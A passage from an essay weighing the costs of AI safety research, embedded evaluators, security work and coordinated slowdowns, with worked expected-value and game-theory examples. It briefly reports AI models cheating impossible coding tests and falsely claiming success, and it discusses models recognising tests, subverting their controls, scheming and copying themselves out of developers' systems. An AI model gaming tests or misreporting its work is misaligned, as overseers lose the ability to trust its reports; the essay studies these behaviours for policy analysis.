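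Fairness is also a reason to pay attention to catastrophe. A catastrophe short of extinction would probably hit poor people hardest, as COVID-19 often did. Most of the people at risk have no say in how companies develop AI and may gain little from it.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about whether to add harms up. On one view, associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, we should instead compare how strongly each individual could object. If everyone faces a 1% chance of death, they all have a serious objection. At one in a million, Jones's method values the risk at $10 a person, and a wrongly imprisoned man has a far stronger objection than anyone else. The small objections still add up to $82 billion worldwide, so people who agree on the probability can disagree about which harm to prioritize. This disagreement shrinks as the probability rises.

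Some philosophers hold that extinction doesn't wrong people who never come to exist, because there is nobody to wrong. Others think the loss of all future lives would be the worst thing about it. This dispute doesn't arise for a permanent dictatorship, because the people born under it would exist and could be wronged.

### When the two kinds of work really compete

Many people working on nearer harms don't see them as competing with catastrophic risks for attention. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously and objects only to making human-level AI the sole focus. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field shouldn't draw a sharp line between catastrophic and other harms. Some measures, such as incident reporting, can help address both.

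Work on catastrophe and work on nearer harms compete when they draw on the same fixed resource, such as a regulator's staff, a legislature's calendar or a foundation's annual budget. They also conflict when a measure that reduces one harm increases another. Gebru and colleagues want the law to make developers disclose their training data and the design of their models, so that outsiders can find bias and stolen work. Someone worried about bioweapons may want parts of the same information kept secret. Monitoring conversations to catch a would-be poisoner reduces other users' privacy. A stricter filter may stop more dangerous requests but also wrongly block more people who write in a dialect it handles badly. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages in standard English and 3% in African American English, tightening it until both rates double adds one wrong refusal per hundred harmless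 messages in standard English and three per hundred in African American English.

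## Is research on control and security worth its cost if the risk may be small?

Funding research can be the best choice over a wide range of probabilities, but only if the research works. The phrase "safety research" also covers very different activities, and some of them would be worth paying for even if AI were never going to cause a catastrophe. Four questions help to separate them:

- What is the work worth if catastrophe was never likely?
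- How much does it lower the risk if catastrophe was likely?
- What harm could it do?
- Can it wait?

Let *B* be the work's ordinary benefits, *R* the losses it would prevent if the risk is high, *H* the harm it does, *K* its cost, and *q* the chance that the risk is high. The work is worth doing when

q > (H + K − B) / R

As an example with invented numbers, a project might cost $10 million, do $1 million of harm, and prevent $1 billion of losses if the risk is high. If it has no ordinary benefits, it is worth funding when *q*, the probability that the risk is high, is above 1.1%. With $8 million of ordinary benefits, the threshold falls to 0.3%. With $12 million of ordinary benefits, the project is worth funding even if *q* is zero, so people who disagree about catastrophe can agree to fund it. Even a worthwhile project may be cheaper or better informed if it starts later.

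| Kind of work | Value if catastrophe was never likely | Effect on the risk if it was | Possible harm | Can it wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring the links | Shows which precautions people can drop | None unless somebody acts on the results | False assurance | Mostly not, because trends need early data |
| Control and alignment research | More dependable products | Possibly large, but hard to check | Faster AI progress, false assurance | Some of it |
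| Security | Fewer break-ins today | Useful against misuse and escape, little use against gradual loss of control | The same tools help attackers | No |
| Defences that work whatever the cause | Protection from natural disease and accidents | Large for pandemics, small for a takeover | Usually small | No, because they take years to build |

### Measuring the links

In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but further observations soon ruled out the impact. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with catastrophic misalignment. They call both risks speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could help show whether it is. They therefore want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself, and they support more funding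 for research on AI's risks and benefits. Such research can appeal both to people who expect it to show that the risk is small and to people who expect the opposite.

Some of the missing information is basic. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how malicious people use AI. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, relies on news reports, so it mostly contains incidents that journalists chose to cover. If companies had to report incidents, researchers could also count the ones that don't make the news and learn how often safeguards fail without anyone getting hurt.

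This work is hard to postpone. METR could estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled only because data from earlier years were available for comparison. A company that waits until 2028 to start recording how much AI contributes to its research will not be able to tell how much that contribution has grown since 2026.

But a measurement alone doesn't stop a deployment. Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that the law often requires mature industries to model their risks. They sketch a similar system for AI, in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the model, and a regulator compares the result with a preset limit before allowing deployment. AI companies now do parts of the first two steps, but without the third, a bad result may lead only to an argument about the test.

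### Outside assessors

Until recently, outside testers usually examined a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the procedures and monitoring around a model as much as on the model itself. And a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research adds that the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it.

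In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers those redactions justified, which is valuable because readers at least learn that something is missing and whether an informed outsider objects.

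*Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes OpenAI's arrangement, which gives four organisations narrower tasks. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or controls, or those of their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

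OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but considers the partners credible and the investigations valuable, and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily. Six weeks may well be enough to find flaws in a set of tests, but it is hardly enough to notice a bad practice that appears only when the company is in a hurry.

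Assessment on this scale is expensive. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, a combined average of at least $400 million a year. There are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

It is also unsettled who should pay for independent evaluation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture but says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but Anthropic still decides whether to renew the contract.

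Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The last point is the most serious. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a regulator with legal powers backs those examiners, whereas METR can only publish its findings. Gyges's case on independence looks weaker since October, when METR called part of Anthropic's risk report far from adequate. However, a company can tolerate a lot of criticism from an assessor who still concludes that the risk is low.

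### When an assessment makes things worse

Weak assessments can do harm if people relax because of them. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, describes doubts about the state of the science as well as the field's independence. Suppose a test misses a share *m* of dangerous models, and the developer stops every one it catches. If nobody changes their behaviour after a clean result, the test reduces the risk to *m* times what it was. If the clean result leads the developer to drop other precautions, so that each missed model becomes *k* times as likely to do harm, the test makes matters worse when

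k > 1 / m

A test that misses half of all dangerous models still helps unless complacency more than doubles the danger from the models it misses. One that misses 90% does net harm if complacency raises that danger by more than about 11%. False assurance is therefore a strong objection only to poor tests. However, nobody knows the miss rate for the most dangerous behaviour, since there are no confirmed cases to test on.

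Assessors can reduce the damage by saying what they did not examine. An essential part of Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI was that Apollo could explain the conditions and limits of its work.

### More dependable models

Control research aims to limit the harm AI systems can do if alignment fails. Both control and alignment research are useful even if no catastrophe would occur, because customers don't want an agent that cheats on its tasks or breaks into other people's computers. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that alignment can stop determined misuse. But they credit it with reducing harmful and biased outputs and helping to make language models commercially usable (quoted in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*).

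This ordinary value also weakens the case for outside funding. If research improves a product, the company that sells it has a reason to pay for the research, and a donor's grant may only replace the company's money. Donors probably achieve more by funding work that no company profits from, such as outside checks of a company's safety claims.

It is much harder to establish how much this research lowers the risk of catastrophe. The most encouraging evidence is about how quickly AI can do some of the research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026) describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

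The title calls the ten failures "well-characterized". Somebody had already decided what to measure for each one, so the agents could try an idea, check the score and try again. But nobody has a comparable score for whether a future system would seize power.

Choosing which research to do is a different skill, and AI is worse at it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between the two safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so the best model's result is at the edge of that range. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and one below it. The experts' labels can also be wrong, since a proposal that experts like can still fail. But so far there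 is no sign that models get better at this kind of judgement as they improve at other things.

Slow judgement limits how much fast experiments help. If researchers spend half of a project producing results and half deciding what to try and what the results mean, producing the results ten times faster makes the whole project only 1.8 times faster.

### Convincing and wrong

A more worrying possibility is that automated research produces a convincing answer that is wrong. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that this could happen even if the AI agents doing the research have no wish to sabotage it:

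1. Nobody can safely put a powerful AI system in a position to do serious harm and see what it does. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge what these imply.
2. People judge such questions badly. An agent that learns from their approval will tend to make the mistakes that they don't notice.
3. Somebody has to combine many uncertain results into one overall estimate of safety, and the results may share a hidden flaw.
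4. In most sciences, later work exposes the mistakes. Physicists widely believed in the ether, a substance that supposedly carried light, until experiments and a better theory made them give it up. With a powerful AI system, a company might act on the wrong estimate before anyone had time to correct it.

The third step can make a large difference. Suppose a model is equally likely to be scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective) or not, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰ to 1, and the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same assumption and together provide only as much evidence as one, the chance is 33%. Treating them as independent would then understate the chance by a factor of more than 300, even if every paper were correct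 on its own terms.

Bowkis and colleagues give some evidence about the second step. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People can catch many such errors fairly easily today. The prediction that they will become harder to catch rests on argument, and the paper doesn't estimate how often an automated programme would fail. The fourth step applies most to systems that could do irreversible damage, which are the ones that matter here. It applies much less to present systems, because companies can survive their mistakes with them and learn.

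Research by humans also has a problem with verification. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found no independent verification of the central claim in any of them. One person did the coding and the sample is tiny, so the true share of papers with such verification could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten papers openly discussed their limitations, but that is no substitute for having someone else repeat the experiment.

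### Does safety research make AI more dangerous?

Some critics worry that safety research speeds up the technology it is supposed to make safe. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers developed partly to make AI systems follow human intentions. It then helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large.

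Companies might soon have found such a profitable method anyway, but they would then have soon found its safety benefits too, so the research deserves less credit as well as less blame. It is better to compare how much a project advances safety with how much it speeds up dangerous systems. A project that does three months' worth of the safety work the field needs and brings dangerous systems forward by one month leaves people about two months better prepared, while one with those figures reversed leaves them about two months worse prepared.

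This comparison favours some topics over others. Methods that make models more capable assistants have large commercial effects, while a test for hidden aims, or a way to tell when ten papers share a flaw, does little to attract customers. Control research also has a side effect, because good safeguards may persuade a company to use a model it would otherwise have kept switched off.

Supporters of control research argue that it gives people more time. The AI Futures Project expects control to work while AI systems are close to human level but to fail against much more capable ones, so it regards early control as "invaluable" mainly for the chance to find a better method. On this view, control research has little value unless somebody uses the time to look for one.

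People will need methods for checking AI agents' alignment research before they hand that research over, so work on those methods can't wait until the agents are available. Postponing experiments with a clear score is reasonable if agents will soon do them at a fraction of today's cost. Bowkis and colleagues suggest some work on checking methods that could start now. For example, one team could hide errors in a collection of papers and another could try to find them with AI's help. Researchers could also give agents the records of a finished project that is too recent to be in their training data, and see whether the agents reach the right conclusions.

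### Security, and a bad week for PHP

Security research includes protecting AI models from theft and protecting everybody's software from attack. The theft of a model, like an open release, defeats any protection that depends on the developer controlling access. Theft would also expose the company's trade secrets, which gives it a reason to pay for much of this work. The same security measures make it harder for a model to copy itself out of the developer's systems. But they may delay misuse by only a few months if open models catch up that quickly.

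Software needs protection whether or not AI ever causes a catastrophe. On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models. Without AI, these flaws might have gone unfixed for years.

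The discovery was also dangerous. Word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with similar models would act before the fixes were in place. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By October 26, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

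The case supports security research, but it also shows that finding flaws is not enough. Suppose administrators repair half of the remaining vulnerable servers every three days. After one day, 79% are still vulnerable, and after six days, 25%. If AI cuts the time to build an attack from six days to one, the attacker has about three times as many targets, even if defenders work as fast as before. Research that speeds up repairs may therefore be worth more than research that finds additional flaws, especially for organisations with few technical staff.

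Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly optimistic about this contest. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), they point out that automated tools, many of them free, have for years been far better than unaided people at finding software flaws. These tools helped defenders because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor still expect some disruption during the transition, since teenagers once brought down leading shopping sites. They think the AI companies' own security programmes are important but not enough, and they worry most about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. Public money is also least likely to replace private spending at these organisations.

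This work can't wait for better forecasts of catastrophe, because the flaws already exist and defenders will lose any head start they don't use.

### Defences that work whatever the cause

Hospitals that can treat many infectious patients are useful whether a disease came from a bat, a laboratory or a terrorist who used AI, and so is monitoring sewage for new viruses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a natural pandemic has a 1% chance of occurring each year and would cause $10 trillion of losses. The expected loss is $100 billion a year, so a surveillance programme that costs $1 billion a year pays for itself if it reduces the losses by 1%, even without counting any protection against AI-assisted attacks.

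Narayanan and Kapoor suggest other measures of this sort, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to try to get past the controls. These work at the materials and production stages of a biological attack. Protective measures can also do harm. Monitoring can invade privacy, and a project that collects unknown animal viruses to study them could start the outbreak it was meant to prevent. But these risks are familiar, and people can usually limit them.

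Such measures cover only some of the chains, though, and do little against a takeover or a gradual loss of control.

### Resilience or restricted access?

Defences that work whatever the cause of harm are part of a broader strategy that Narayanan and Kapoor call resilience. Resilience means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage and keep functioning. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI, for instance by licensing developers or banning open-weight models.

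Their main objection to nonproliferation is that it is brittle. It depends on a single barrier, and everything behind that barrier is exposed if someone leaks a model or finds a much cheaper way to train one. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. Nonproliferation would also leave more of society relying on a few models, so a flaw in one could affect everybody, as worms once spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. Their 2026 essay compares AI with nuclear weapons. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it was feasible only because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain.

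They divide resilience into four groups of measures. Three of them they call "no regret" policies, which should help whatever AI turns out to be:

- protecting democracy, the free press and fair labour markets
- building up technical expertise in government, research on risks, and transparency
- developing early warnings, specific defences, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers

The measures in the fourth group, such as open releases of models and more competition, would help if AI develops like earlier technologies but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend them cautiously and advise being ready to change course.

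Critics reply that some harms leave nobody able to recover. The AI Futures Project argues that shifting the balance from attack to defence makes sense for some risks but not for misaligned AI. If the defender's AI is misaligned as well as the attacker's, the two might make a deal. The project also doubts that spreading AI widely helps governments respond to surprises. It argues that cutting off funds to terrorists is easier with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

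The choice between resilience and restrictions depends heavily on how likely irreversible harm is. Suppose a recoverable disaster has a 10% chance of happening and would cause a loss of 10, while an irreversible one has a 1% chance and would cause a loss of 1,000. The expected loss is 11. If resilience halves the damage from the recoverable disaster but can't help with the other, the expected loss falls to 10.5. If restrictions make each disaster a tenth less likely, it falls to 9.9. If the chance of the irreversible disaster is only 0.01%, the expected loss starts at 1.1, and resilience reduces it to 0.6, while restrictions reduce it only to 0.99. Someone who accepts every practical point that Narayanan and Kapoor make about resilience could therefore still prefer restrictions, and someone who accepts that restrictions work could still prefer resilience.

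The example understates the value of resilience, because some resilience measures also prevent disasters. A free press and strong courts could interrupt a gradual loss of control long before it became permanent. The example may also overstate the value of restrictions, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to delay access by a few months at most. They accept that giving defenders early access to a new model can be useful. The value of a short delay depends on how much defenders strengthen their defences during it.

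Waiting for proof is riskier when the harm is irreversible. The AI Futures Project recalls an article from March 3, 2020, in which the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about COVID-19. Some people extended the growth curve and expected a global pandemic, while others said that the world rarely changes so fast. The second way of thinking usually gives better forecasts, but it would have been a poor reason not to prepare. One correct alarm doesn't prove that the alarm about AI is correct, and the AI Futures Project more or less concedes this by mentioning the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. The example supports cheap preparation much better than expensive restrictions.

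The two sides mostly agree on modest preparation. The AI Futures Project describes Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies" and supports many of their proposals, including transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. But Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2026 that they had yet to see concrete US federal action even on measures that both camps want. They attributed this partly to how hard it has become for the government to pass laws and coordinate its agencies. AI companies have since pledged to work with independent evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

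## Is work on coordination and slowing down worth its cost?

The value of slowing down depends on what others do as well as on the size of the risk. A developer that slows down alone loses customers and investors, while much of the danger remains because its rivals carry on. A country that slows down alone has the same problem. By contrast, a hospital that repairs its software is safer whether or not other hospitals do the same.

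### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between racing and slowing down. With invented numbers, each gains 10 if both race and 9 if both slow, because slowing delays some of the benefits. If only one slows, the racer gains 16 and the other gains 2. A catastrophe would cost each of them 100. Its probability is *r* if both race, 0.8*r* if one does and 0.4*r* if neither does. If *r* is 10%, the expected payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

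| | B races | B slows |
|---|---|---|
| **A races** | 0, 0 | 8, −6 |
| **A slows** | −6, 8 | 5, 5 |

Whatever B does, A does better by racing, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 0, although both would have got 5 by slowing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and Connor Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Council on Foreign Relations), both apply the term to the AI companies.

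A different estimate of *r* can make it a different game:

- **Below about 1.7%**, both developers do better if both race, so there is nothing to coordinate.
- **From 1.7% to 17.5%**, they face the prisoner's dilemma.
- **From 17.5% to 40%**, each prefers to slow if the other does, but to race if the other races.
- **Above 40%**, each does better by slowing even if the other races.

In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In this example, restraint is rational without enforcement if *r* is between 17.5% and 40% and each side is confident that the other will slow down. If *r* is 10%, confidence isn't enough, because each side would gain by cheating even if it trusted the other to slow down. People who disagree about the size of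 the risk may therefore also disagree about whether governments need to reassure each other or punish cheating.

Real races have more than two participants, which makes agreement harder. If eight developers each independently had a 95% chance of complying, the chance that all eight complied would be 66%.

### What verification changes

Suppose A and B agree to slow down, with *r* at 10%, and each has a probability *d* of detecting cheating in time to start racing again. A cheat that the other side catches gets 0 instead of 8, so cheating is worth 8(1 − *d*) on average. Complying is worth 5 if the other side complies. Neither side gains by cheating if

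8(1 − d) < 5, or d > 37.5%

Inspectors therefore don't have to catch every violation, but false alarms raise the share they must catch. If there is a 20% chance that a false alarm ends the agreement, complying is worth only 4, and inspectors have to catch more than half of all cheating. A direct line between governments could help by letting one side explain an accident before the other mistakes it for a violation.

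Verification can sustain an agreement more easily than it can start one. If inspectors catch half of all cheating and A expects B to cheat, A gets −3 on average by complying and 0 by racing.

Inspectors of a slowdown would have some physical evidence, because training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, in data centres that can use as much electricity as a city. They would find it harder to tell what the chips are doing, or whether researchers have found a way to get the same result with fewer of them. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks a slowdown might be harder to agree on than Cold War limits on nuclear weapons were.

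In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) regards embedded outside evaluators as the key to verifying any promise to slow down. They could see training methods and internal practices that nobody can infer from a building's power use. But an American company and an American nonprofit can arrange this much more easily than rival states can, because the states would have to let outsiders into some of their most valuable laboratories.

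### Tools, agreements and halts

People often use "slowing down AI" for three activities with very different costs.

| Activity | What it involves | Main costs | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research into the means of slowing | Developing ways to monitor computing power, verify promises and report incidents | Staff, equipment and some loss of secrecy | A small chance that people will need to slow down |
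| An agreement to use those means | Promising to slow under stated conditions and accepting inspections | Less freedom to act, and losses if a rival cheats | A plausible danger and inspections that work |
| A halt | Stopping the development of more capable systems | Delayed benefits and possibly large economic losses | Strong evidence that the risk is high, that others will stop too and that the time will reduce the risk |

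Suppose research into ways to slow AI development costs $1 billion, and a well-timed slowdown would be worth $2 trillion more than it cost. The research is worth its cost if it has more than a one in 2,000 chance of making such a slowdown possible. A halt, however, incurs its full cost even if it turns out to have been unnecessary.

The research is also useful because a government that discovers a danger may not have time to develop the tools then, and having them does not oblige it to use them. Opponents of a halt can reasonably worry that the tools would make a halt more likely, or that a government would use its monitoring powers for other purposes. These worries are a reason to decide in advance who may use the tools and when, but they are a weaker reason not to research whether the tools work.

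### What 1,171 employees asked for

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could speed up progress so much that people couldn't understand or control the resulting systems, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a Google vice-president responsible for safety. By August 4, the petition had more than 1,300 signatures, according to *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Office of Josh Gottheimer, 2026).

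*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the statement's aim as building tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The statement contained no call for a pause, no speed limit, no trigger for a slowdown and no commitments for the signatories' employers. Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

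So many signatures from people who could lose money in a slowdown are evidence that their concern is sincere. They are weaker evidence that the companies would slow down, because the request required almost no sacrifice from their employers.

In September, Amodei went beyond the statement and wrote that companies must slow down how quickly they improve their models. He proposed three steps: evaluators embedded at every leading company, common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He said that pacing does not mean halting progress. According to Connor Martin, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him within 24 hours.

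Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, and the second may need new legal permission. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination will require government support. Investors also discourage a slowdown. AI stocks fell after the leaders' statements, and Axios reports that a record one-third of American wealth is in shares tied to AI.

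### Governments have agreed to talk

In early September 2026, the United States and China were about to resume official talks on AI safety after a two-year gap. A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster warned that such talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) recommended a modest aim, that each side learn enough about the other's fears and precautions to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for reckless acceleration. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) adds that the United States has a security interest in such talks even if it doesn't trust China, share its models or slow down.

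After a summit in Washington later that month, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The White House also said the two countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese government's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still called it AI. This small difference is a reason to check each government's account of an agreement against the other's. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that in mid-November the two countries were still developing the channel and planned to exchange methods for testing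 advanced models.

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, they disagreed in public. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC after the trip that the two leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Pressure for safety may also be growing inside China. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) argues that the country's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue.

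Britain wants a broader agreement. It will hold the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
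- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

The British government has promised that its AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. It also wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting for agreement could help Britain avoid rules that other countries don't follow, but a slow negotiation would delay protections Britain could adopt alone.

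None of the four guardrails limits how fast anyone may develop AI, but together with the American and Chinese plans, they would provide some of the tools needed for a slowdown, such as independent checks and incident reports. As of early December 2026, the United States and China, which have the leading developers, have not announced an agreement to slow down.

### The case against slowing down

Some of the objections depend more than others on how likely a catastrophe is. In the study that Lohn discusses, the sceptical forecasters put the risk at 0.1% and the worried ones at 25%. These figures serve here as the low and high estimates.

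Slowing down would **delay medical and scientific benefits**, an argument Amodei makes from personal experience. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Suppose, for illustration, that a one-year delay leads to 10 million more deaths. At the low estimate of extinction risk, even a delay that removed the whole risk would save only 8.2 million lives in expectation, so it would not be worth it. At the high estimate, the delay would be worth it if it reduced the risk from 25% to below about 24.9%. Under Bostrom's more optimistic assumptions about medicine, it would have to reduce the risk by about two percentage points. These figures count only people alive today. The delay would do less medical harm if doctors and scientists kept using existing models in the meantime.

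Critics also fear that rules limiting who may build advanced AI could concentrate power in a few companies or states. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of seeking regulation that benefits itself. He also writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice companies' commercial advantage or America's lead, but smaller companies and other countries worry about that very outcome. If a slowdown raised the chance of a permanent dictatorship by two percentage points, the increase would be 20 times the whole risk the slowdown was meant to reduce, at the low estimate of that risk. At the high estimate, the slowdown could still be worthwhile if it reduced the original risk by much more than two points. A halt that applied equally to the leading companies might concentrate power less than a licence that let only them continue.

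The most common objection in Washington is that slowing down means **losing to a rival**. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, treat even China's diplomacy on AI rules as a threat to America's position. In the two-developer example, a developer that slows alone does worse at both estimates, with a payoff of about 2 instead of 10 at the low one and −18 instead of −15 at the high one. But if both slow, the objection no longer applies at the high estimate, because each gets −1 instead of −15.

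The size of a country's lead also limits how much time it can gain by slowing down alone. If American developers are six months ahead and work at half speed while China's continue at full speed, the lead lasts a year. The Americans spend that year on six months' worth of progress, so they gain six months. Stopping completely would also gain them six months. They could gain more if China's progress depended on copying theirs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but that is at least twice the six months gained here.

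The last objection is that governments might adopt rules based on poor evidence and then be unable to change them. Amodei thinks the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones available then. If the low estimate is right, a mistaken rule could do harm for years and prevent almost nothing, but if the high estimate is right, waiting for good evidence could be the worse mistake. Making rules expire unless governments renew them would reduce the harm from mistaken ones, though the companies and officials who benefit from a rule would probably lobby to keep it.

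### The case for a halt

Supporters of a halt argue that developers are approaching systems they may be unable to control, that AI-driven research is shortening the time left to prepare, and that nobody could undo a takeover. Britain's AI Security Institute has also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If safety methods are not ready and the risk is high, slowing development may only delay the danger a little. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty to stop development.

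Connor Martin finds a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if people can invent a technology, somebody eventually will. Anyone who accepts this will see an indefinite pause as impractical and hope at best to slow progress enough to put protections in place. The belief is too strong as a general rule, since there is still no confirmed case of human cloning, though scientists cloned a sheep in 1996. But cloning a person would bring no military advantage and little profit, so refraining from it has been much easier than halting AI would be.

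A halt also achieves little unless people use the time well. Chip factories would presumably keep running, so developers might restart with far more computing power than they had when they stopped. Amodei asked what people would do with the extra time under the 2023 proposal, and the same question applies to any halt. He thinks there is now an answer, because today's models are good enough research subjects.

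The following calculation combines these conditions. Suppose a two-year halt costs 20 million lives through delayed medicine, has a probability *c* of winning enough compliance to work, and reduces the risk of extinction by a share *s* if it does. Counting only people alive today, the halt saves more lives than it costs if the original risk is above

20 million / (8.2 billion × c × s)

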